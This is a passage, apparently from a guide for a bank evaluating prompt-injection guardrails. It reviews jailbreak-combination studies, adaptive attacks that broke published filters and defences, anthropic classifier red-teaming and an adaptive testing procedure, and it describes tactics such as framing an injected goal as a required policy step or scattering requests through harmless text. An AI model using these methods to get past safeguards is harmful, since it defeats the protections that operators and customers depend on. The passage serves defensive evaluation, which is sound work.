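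Attacks can also leak while people are writing them. A tester who asks a public chatbot for help reveals the attack to the company that runs it, and the chatbot may refuse to help. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their harmful requests because proprietary ones often refused. The bank can run such a model on its own machines to translate attacks and suggest variations.

### Combining known techniques

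The bank's testers don't have to invent every trick themselves. They can also put known techniques together in combinations that nobody has published. Timm and colleagues, working for FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own:

- 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as an unfinished technical manual for the model to complete
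- 21 additions, such as a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image
- 6 fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail

Including or leaving out each of the 21 additions alone gives about two million combinations. Adding the other techniques and removing invalid combinations left more than 100 million. The researchers generally rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the famous ones. They were interested in the underlying trick, which often still works in a new form.

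They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker against four leading models in June and July 2026. The 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five risk areas, covered weapons of mass casualty and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 goals per area. If it achieved at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new goals in that area, and if it passed that round, on all 72. They counted a combination as a *universal jailbreak* if it achieved at least 75% of the 72 goals in an area.

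| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked in at least one risk area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert's search and the random search did best against the same models in the same risk areas (a rank correlation of 0.93 for the two weaker models). A bank without an experienced attacker could therefore use random combinations to find a filter's weak areas, then hire someone to explore them.

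The bank can't tell from the table which filter to buy. Timm and colleagues tested whole models through their developers' own services, so the results combine the model's training with whatever filters and monitors the developer had added. A filter sold separately might do better or worse. The researchers sent their attacks as chat messages and did not test instructions planted in documents for an agent to read. They fixed all of the attacks in advance, leaving out methods that revise an attack in response to the target. The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", though it suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts.

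The bank can use this method on a smaller scale. Four core strategies, five optional additions, and either one of three transformations or none give 4 × 2⁵ × 4 = 512 combinations for each goal, from which the bank can draw a random sample. Limiting each attack to one transformation is sensible because FAR.AI's researchers found that stacking several tends to produce text the model can't read. These attacks still rely on known tricks, so the bank also needs the attack families its own writers have devised.

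### Shared tests with private items

Several organisations run tests whose items they don't publish. Gray Swan has 17 benchmarks with private items, including one for indirect prompt injection, which is closer to the bank's problem than a chemical weapons test. It gets its attacks from public contests, which have paid participants more than $1 million in prizes, so the attacks come from many more people than a bank could hire. The results are also recent, as Gray Swan added Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol to its tracker in November 2026.

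Private test items can still reach the companies being tested. Running a benchmark on a hosted model sends every item to the developer's servers, and attacks from contests have presumably passed through the servers of the models they targeted. The developers could study both in their logs.

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which measures how often a model answers harmful prompts safely before and after jailbreaks are applied to the prompts. They call the difference the *resilience gap*. According to MLCommons, 35 of the 39 text models tested got a lower grade under attack, and the average share of safe answers fell by 19.81 percentage points.

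MLCommons keeps the exact attack texts secret, but Goel and colleagues explain that the jailbreaks are public and widely known. The MLCommons prompts they modify also come from a public dataset. A developer can't copy the test but may well have trained on the same techniques, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

The benchmark's automated judge also makes many errors. It passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and failed 29.7% of safe ones, so a model that answered every prompt safely would still appear unsafe about 30% of the time. MLCommons itself describes these error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which would include a bank's decision to accept a filter.

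Version 0.7 followed in February 2026 with the classification of attacks described above and a method for future tests, but MLCommons (2026) states that it is not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues withheld scores because nobody had checked how reliable the judge was on each kind of attack, and an average could hide the kinds it judged poorly. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June the MLCommons benchmark page still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft.

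Both organisations mainly test models, so their scores can help the bank choose the model behind its filter. The bank needs its own attacks to test the filter itself.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the bank sends 50 new attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a filter that lets through 1 attack in 50 has a reasonable chance of a clean run. If the true rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attacks is:

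(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. It is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 50 attacks, the bound is about 3 ÷ 50 = 6%, so a perfect score on 50 attacks can't show that a filter meets the bank's 5% limit. Showing that takes a clean run of 59 attacks, and showing a rate of at most 1% takes 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

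FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is based on the same rule. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but they calculated the cost as if about three of the combinations had worked, because a result of zero can't rule out three at 95% confidence.

The bank can allow some attacks to succeed, but then it needs a larger test.

| Successful attacks | Attacks needed to show a rate of at most 5% | Attacks needed to show a rate of at most 1% |
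|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

With 200 attacks, the bank can accept at most four successes if it wants 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than 5%. Even after the project manager argued 14 successes down to eight out of 196, the guardrail would still have failed this test, because the observed rate is about 4% but the 95% upper bound is about 7%.

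A small test can also reject a good filter. If the filter's true failure rate is 2.5% of attacks, half the bank's limit, it has only about a 44% chance of letting through no more than the four allowed in a test of 200. With 400 attacks, the bank can allow 12 to get through, and the same filter has about an 80% chance of passing. A supplier confident in its product therefore has a reason to want a larger test.

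The upper bound is much higher for each family than for the whole mixture. If the bank tries 200 attacks, 20 from each of ten families, and none succeeds, the bound is about 1.5% for the mixture but about 14% for any one family, because only 20 of the attacks were of that kind.

#### Rewordings are not independent trials

If a tester writes ten attacks and has a language model reword each one 30 times, the 300 results contain much less information than results from 300 separate attacks would. A filter that detects the trick behind one attack will probably catch most of its rewordings too. Sending the same text 30 times has the same problem.

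Timm and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they count successful jailbreaks, so that ten variants of one idea don't look like ten separate weaknesses. They measure how much two attacks overlap by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques they use between them. Two attacks with three techniques each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. For groups of equal size, with no overlap between groups, their formula for the effective number of attacks simplifies to:

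effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the total number of attacks, *m* is the number in each group and *r* is the overlap within a group. The bank can use the same formula as a rough guide to its failed attacks, with *r* measuring how similarly the filter treats the rewordings.

| Similarity within each group of 30 (r) | Effective number out of 300 | Upper bound if none succeeds |
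|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If every attack fails, all the groups look the same, so the results can't show which row applies. The cautious choice is to count ten ideas as ten trials. Rewordings are still worth sending because they show whether the filter catches a trick reliably or only in one form. The bank should still report the results by idea.

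#### What the bound covers

The calculation also assumes that the tested attacks are a random sample of the attacks the bank cares about. The bank can get closer to this by having its writers produce, say, 600 distinct attacks and drawing 300 at random, so that nobody chooses which ones are used. The bound then applies to attacks that these writers would produce, in the families and languages tested. If none of the attacks was in Polish, the bound doesn't apply to Polish attacks. It also doesn't cover attackers who learn from each failure, because the writers had no feedback from the filter.

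Attack writers also vary in skill. According to Gray Swan's contest figures, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke at least one model, so about three-quarters never succeeded. If the bank's writers resemble that majority, 299 failed attacks may show only that the writers aren't very good. The bank can check by giving them a filter it already knows to be weak. If they can't get past that filter either, the bank should find better writers before drawing conclusions about the product.

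## What adaptive attacks have done to guardrails

The bank's attack writers sent each attack once and got no feedback from the filter. An attacker who gets feedback may be able to beat a filter that stopped all of those attacks.

Suppose an attack email has five parts, such as a greeting and a reason for the request, and the attacker can word each part in ten ways. That makes 10⁵ = 100,000 possible emails. Suppose also that only one gets past the filter. If the bank tests 300 at random, it has a 0.3% chance of including that one, so it will almost certainly see no successes and correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of these emails work.

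An attacker guessing at random would need about 50,000 tries on average. But suppose he can see the filter's score, and it drops a little whenever he finds the right wording for any one part. He tries ten greetings, keeps the one with the lowest score and moves on to the next part. He has the winning email after at most 50 tries. He is searching for the same errors that the bank's test only samples.

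Real wording is less tidy than this, and an attacker who learns only whether a message got through will need more tries. Even so, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which adaptive attackers planted instructions in material read by Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets apparently resisted however often the attacker tried.

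An attack can also be adaptive without being new. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks their automated search had produced and noticed only strategies that were already in the literature or on the internet. The search had just found versions of those strategies that particular defences missed.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. In the early 2010s they found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many proposed defences stopped existing attacks but later failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

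The closest parallel to a guardrail is a detector that checks for altered pictures before the classifier sees them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten such detection methods. An attacker could look for a picture that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't help much either, because it failed against attackers who adapted. According to Nasr and colleagues, training gave meaningful protection only when it generated fresh attacks against the classifier as it learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

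They consider the testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. Researchers often reuse a fixed list of prompts, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Such programs are also much less effective on text than on images, where programs that needed little computation broke defences better than any person could. Skilled people still routinely beat the programs at attacking language models. One of the best-known programs, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token suffix, so a defence can survive GCG simply because the run was short.

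### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defences. Their attackers all worked in the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. The attackers differed in how they chose the revisions:

- *Gradient attacks* use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. The team considered these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
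- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks. It had five rounds per session to improve an attack, with 32 sessions for each target, and the team updated its weights according to the scores.
- *Search* keeps a pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to improve on a selection of them, for up to 800 attempts per goal. Because "it failed" gives the search nothing to work with, a second model rates each failure from 1 to 10.
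- *Human attackers* entered an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that keep the model to the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% against each |
| Training the model on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
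| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that an attack should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% against MELON |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the search raised it to 96%.

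The MELON result also shows that knowing a defense's design helps an attacker. The search achieved 76% of its goals without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% when the researchers supplied that information. The bank's requirement assumes an attacker who has read the filter's public documentation, so the bank's testers should read it too.

### How the filters did

The four filters matter most to the bank. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, the simulated office where Liu also tested detectors. The table shows results with two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The middle three columns are all for Gemini.

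| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini | Search succeeds, Gemini | Median attempts to first success, Gemini | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how replay tests can mislead a buyer. It stopped every fixed attack but failed on 71% of the goals when the attacks were adaptive. PromptGuard and Model Armor did little better than no filter even against the fixed attack, so replaying it would at least have alerted a buyer to their weakness.

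Even without a filter, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack. If the bank had replayed these attacks against an agent built on that model, it would have seen a perfect score whichever filter it was testing. The researchers left some goals out of the Protect AI row because the filter had redacted the data the attacker was supposed to steal, so the 81% in that row doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

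Half of the successful searches needed no more than the median number of attempts, so with Gemini the search achieved at least a third of its goals within 46 attempts against every filter. The bank's illustrative limit is 10% within 50 attempts, which these filters would have exceeded by a wide margin. However, the search could see each filter's score, an advantage the bank's attacker lacks.

PIGuard resisted attacks better, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% without a filter to 39%. In Liu's test, which held false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks. The two tests differed in other ways, but PIGuard's resistance in the first test probably came partly from blocking a great deal of legitimate work.

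### Why the filters missed the attacks

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. They contained no suspicious words and never told the agent to disregard its user.

The bank would face the same problem with invoices. Suppose an invoice includes a line asking customers to copy billing questions to the shop's accounts office, as legitimate invoices often do. If the shopkeeper is a fraudster and the agent follows that instruction, a customer's payment details go to an address he controls. The legitimate and fraudulent instructions can be identical except for the address, so a filter that flagged one would have to flag the other.

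Lowering the threshold therefore helps little. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters could not catch such attacks without raising significantly more false alarms, and they already interfered with ordinary work more than the other defences did. With 200,000 messages a day and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the bank cannot flag every invoice that contains an instruction.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trace the problem to what filters measure, which is whether a text resembles known injections. The bank needs to know whether the agent's next action follows from the customer's request. An attacker can keep rewriting the text but can't change that request. One rewritten attack in the paper contained no command, only a remark that a certain step was needed, and the agent still took that step.

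### Adding a second filter

It's tempting to buy two filters. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, both together would miss only 1%.

In practice their errors overlap. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all similar small language models trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so an attack unlike anything in one model's training data is probably unfamiliar to the others too. An adaptive attacker can also keep revising a text until both filters miss it, as attackers did with image classifiers and their detectors.

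Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails. But they give no success rates for any combination, so their work doesn't show how much a second filter hinders an attacker.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of second filter matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction, and compares pairs of filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier human attacks. A probe that read Claude's internal activations, paired with a separate text classifier, let through fewer attacks than a pair of text classifiers. The probe and the text classifier agreed less often than the two text classifiers did about which exchanges looked harmful, so each caught some that the other missed. Because the exchanges were already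 recorded, the test doesn't show how the pair would fare against an attack that searches for a way past it.

A bank that rents its model usually can't read the model's activations, but it can still choose a second filter that is built differently and trained on different data. It should test the two filters as one system, because their false alarms add up. Two filters that each flag 0.1% of harmless messages could flag up to 0.2% between them.

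### How far the October 2025 results carry

The attackers in this study had ample computing power, and their search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster may not have these advantages. A filter that fails after 800 attempts guided by such scores might still stop someone who gives up after five.

The human contest answers part of this objection. The entrants could see the agent's reasoning and actions but weren't told that a defence might be present, and they still broke every defence they faced. The search and the human entrants were both tried on 29 combinations of defence, model and task. The search succeeded on 69% of these, and the entrants together succeeded on all of them.

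That comparison favors the humans because it counts a success if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. A fairer summary is that one very good attacker roughly matched the search, and a crowd did better than either.

The contest's success rates per submission don show how good a filter is. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, but the filter probably didn't help the attackers. Entrants varied widely in skill, and some may have sent the same attack repeatedly, so the rates depend heavily on who entered and how they played. A bank that runs its own contest should count the goals attackers achieve, not the share of submissions that succeed.

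The percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences either. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks differed, and they chose whichever attack they expected to work best. The four filters shared one benchmark, AgentDojo, but they faced just 80 cases from simulated messaging, travel and office work. The researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks as less realistic. Results also depend on the model. The search did worse against GPT-5 Mini than the headline figures suggest, although the researchers expect a larger budget would close much of that gap.

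None of this makes the original claims of near-zero attack success credible again. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring instead of the defence. They also had little commercial reason to make filters look bad, and one of the products they broke, Model Armor, belongs to Google. They still think filters are worth having, because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks using few resources. Most attackers in the Talos logs were of that kind.

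### Later comparisons

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, on two small open models. For each defence, they compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 points on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The average rise across the two models was 15.8 points.

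The true effect of adaptation could be smaller, because some of the rise may come from picking easier targets. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they called a "vulnerable subset", but ran the fixed attacks on all 420. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cases, as the bank should when comparing its own results.

Their paper also proposes a defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. No adaptive attack succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. These are good results, but the researchers tested their own defence, as the creators of most of the 12 broken defences had done. The bank would also need to retrain its model to use RETA.

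#### Rules outside the model

Also in June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reviewed a different approach, used in defences such as CaMeL and Progent. Ordinary software checks each action against a set of permissions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The check happens before the agent can act, whatever the agent has been persuaded to attempt. The bank's rule that its mail system sends statements only to the address on file works this way.

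Such a rule is harder to attack than a filter because an attacker can't get past it by rewording an email. He has to find a harmful action that the rules permit. Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The drop in task completion can also be modest. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

But Narisetty and colleagues found that most of these figures come from fixed attacks, the kind of test that had made the 12 broken defences look good. So they tested Progent with a small open model as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

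They are right to treat this as one small piece of evidence, because they used a single attack template and a weak model may fail to carry out a complicated attack even when nothing stops it. Nasr and colleagues left out several defences of this family because most of their attacks could not have worked against those defences. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. The bank can use permissions to protect statements and payments, but permissions do not prevent a misleading sentence in a reply.

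### Defences that raised the cost of an attack

Some developers have made their safeguards much harder to break. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models. It measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break on questions about biological misuse, but AISI still broke every system it tested.

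*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times behind that comparison, about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one. Xander Davies leads the AISI team that carries out these attacks. His team used a public attack it already knew on the earlier model, so part of the 40-fold difference may come from the later model's developer having blocked familiar attacks. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

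The time needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Companies had spent money on protecting against biological misuse, and he credits the improvement to that spending more than to smarter models. A bank therefore can't assume that a safeguard that resists biological misuse for hours will protect account statements as well.

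More recent results are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, two models withstood the attacks and two did not.

#### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's filters are the best-documented example of a defence that improved under attack. The company paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that would make Claude answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

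| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of those, worked on all eight questions | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers had beaten the previous generation of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having Claude answer in coded language. The output filter checked the answer without the question, which was not always enough to decode it. Anthropic then built a filter that checks both. To save money, the final version runs a lightweight probe on all traffic and sends only the most suspicious part, roughly 5.5%, to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *next generation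 constitutional classifiers* reports a compute overhead of about 1%.

These results are more impressive because the final version refused only 1 request in 2,000. At that rate, it would refuse 100 of the bank's messages a day, half the bank's limit. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took them 30 hours.

The test gives much less support for ranking the last two versions. If the final version had been no better than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would have produced one or none about half the time. The zeros in the table also cover only the paid programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside it found jailbreaks that worked broadly against the two filters in sequence, using substantial effort and automated tools.

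In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against the classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the GPT-5 filter. AISI doesn't say which version of the classifiers it attacked. In May, Anthropic's own researchers ran the same attack on the company's latest deployed filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on which Claude model the filters protected.

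These prices make the attack sound easier than it is. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered hundreds of thousands of refusals would probably have been banned long before succeeding. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages instead of judging each one alone.

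That advice suits the bank. An attack of 660,000 messages is more than three days of its entire traffic, so even simple limits on each customer would stop it. The limits wouldn't help if the attacker could practise on the same filter through an account with the supplier, so the bank should ask whether the supplier watches for customers who trigger unusual numbers of blocks.

An attack complicated enough to pass a filter can also impair the model behind it, as defenders have hoped, but the bank shouldn't rely on this because the loss has been shrinking as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had time to reason. With the attack that AISI had developed, Opus lost 2%. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a selection of jailbreaks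 cut performance by 40% on average, so a jailbreak might make the bank's agent less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

The bank can't install Constitutional Classifiers++ in front of another company's model, and Anthropic designed the tested version for questions about weapons, not for instructions hidden in invoices. Constitutional Classifiers++ still shows that a filter can force attackers to spend days instead of minutes without blocking many customers. That delay may be enough to deter a fraudster who hopes to steal one customer's statement.

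### When an adaptive test is too narrow

Since October 2025, developers have had good reason to report adaptive tests of their own, but some tests described as adaptive are very weak. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its guardrail compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, it checks the prompt against summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. A second agent then inspects the model's answer. In the main test, the guardrail detected 93.9% of jailbreaks against one model, ChatGLM3-6B.

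In one of two tests they describe as adaptive, the researchers tried five standard endings on their jailbreak prompts, meant to make the guardrail answer that it was uncertain. None did so reliably, and the researchers concluded that the guardrail was robust. But the test was fixed, because they chose all five endings in advance and didn't write new ones in response to what the guardrail did. The detection rate also fell from 93.1% with the plainest ending to 85.9% when they combined several tricks, so the share of missed prompts roughly doubled. Some of those prompts may no longer have worked as jailbreaks, but the detection rate doesn't measure that.

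In the other test, which did involve feedback, a language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, until the prompt no longer resembled any stored jailbreak closely enough to trigger a match. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the matching step, 48 got past the whole input check and 20 produced a harmful answer, a success rate of 1.4%. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

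An attacker who can revise a prompt can also send the original, so an adaptive test that includes the original attacks should never have a lower success rate than the fixed test on the same goals. A lower rate reflects a poor revision method. Here the rewriting model received feedback only from the matching step and stopped as soon as a prompt got past that step. It received no feedback on whether the rest of the guardrail still flagged the prompt, or whether the new wording still got the model to answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms may have weakened the attacks. That is plausible, but a real attacker would have noticed and tried something else.

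Their main results better indicate what such an attacker might achieve. The guardrail caught every prompt based on two well-known role-play templates, but some of its stored jailbreaks came from the same source as those templates. Its detection rate was between 70% and 91% against PAIR and TAP, two methods that repeatedly revise a prompt in response to the protected model's answers. Neither method received feedback from the guardrail, so an attack that did might have evaded it more often.

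The same check casts some doubt on the test of Progent, where the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and the fixed attacks 4.2%. The difference is small and could be chance, but these rates provide no evidence that the adaptive attacker was stronger than the fixed list. When a supplier offers the bank results from an adaptive attack, the bank should ask for the results of fixed attacks on the same goals. It should also ask what the attacker saw after each attempt and whether the attacker kept going until the agent did something harmful or the budget ran out.

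## Running an adaptive test within a budget

The bank requires that attackers reach at most 10% of their goals within 50 attempts at each. To test this, the bank needs attackers who revise their attacks, a reliable way to tell when an attack has worked, and a fixed stopping point. If testers keep trying until the money runs out, the bank can't compare the result with its own limit or with the results for another supplier's filter.

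### The procedure

1. Build a copy of the deployed system with the same agent, filter, threshold, tools and permissions. Fill it with invented customers and disconnect it from real mail and payments.
2. Fix the list of goals and write a checker for each one.
3. Save the state of the copy, so that every attempt starts from the same point.
4. Begin each goal with an existing attack, such as one from the bank's private test set.
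5. Run the agent, and let the checker decide whether the attack achieved its goal.
6. After a failure, give the attacker the feedback that the requirement allows. The attacker revises the attack, the bank restores the saved state, and the next attempt begins.
7. Stop at the first success that a person confirms, or after 50 attempts.
8. Repeat the whole search with the filter switched off.

Test results can mislead if the copy behaves differently from what the testers expect. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that attacks on coding tasks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. But a separate classifier for cyber misuse had redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so the published rate almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. Gray Swan, which ran the attacks, also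 found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's reasoning mode because a default setting had changed. The bank should log the model that answered each attempt, its settings, and the version of the filter.

A checker is more useful if it splits the goal into parts. For example, to send a statement to a stranger, the agent has to open the right record, attach the statement and address the email. An attack that gets the agent to attach the statement but not send it has failed, but the attacker can build on it.

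The attacker in the bank's requirement sees the agent's replies but not the filter's scores, so the program that revises the attacks should receive only those replies, even though the checker needs access to everything. Giving the attack program the agent's full activity log as well would make the search faster and a pass more convincing, but if the agent failed, the bank wouldn't know whether a real customer could have done the same. The official result should therefore come from a test that limits the attacker to what the requirement allows.

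Step 8 calls for a fresh search because the attacker shaped the successful attacks to get past the filter. Replaying those attacks with the filter off would miss simpler ones that work on an unprotected agent.

With 40 goals and at most 50 runs per goal in each of the two searches, the test needs at most 4,000 runs. If each run costs, say, $0.50 and takes two minutes, ten copies working in parallel would finish all 4,000 in about 13 hours for $2,000. Paying people to write the goals and check the results will probably cost more.

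### A worked case: BrowseSafe++

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues followed much the same procedure in *BrowseSafe++* to test browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user.

Their benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers left those injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to remove private information. The other pairs reuse injections from an earlier benchmark.

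The adaptive test used 1,024 tasks and seven agents, with up to 64 attempts at each task. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, the checker listed the parts of the attack's goal that the agent hadn't fulfilled. One language model then analyzed the agent's activity to find out why, and a second rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting or position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

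A program like this can easily waste its budget on 64 versions of one idea. To prevent that, Chen and colleagues grouped past attempts by strategy and by which part of the goal they had not yet met. The search favoured groups that had come close to the goal or that it had rarely tried, and it occasionally restarted from the original injection and the best attempts so far.

| Agent | Original injection succeeds | Goals that change data or take an action | Goals that only alter the answer | All goals |
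|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The last three columns give success within 64 attempts, for each kind of goal and then overall. A buyer who only replayed the original injections would have ranked Kimi K2 among the safest of the seven models, but it was the easiest for the adaptive attacker to break. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Kimi K2 on the replay but far better against the adaptive attacker.

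The agents resisted harmful actions better than distorted answers, so the bank should report the two separately. An average of 30.66% would hide how rarely Sonnet 5 took a harmful action, the outcome the bank fears most.

Unlike the bank's attacker, the attacker in this test used a model that could study the agent's actions to diagnose each failure. An attacker who saw only the agent's replies would probably need more attempts. The adaptive test left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the table doesn't show how the best agents of late 2026 would do.

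### What the detector added

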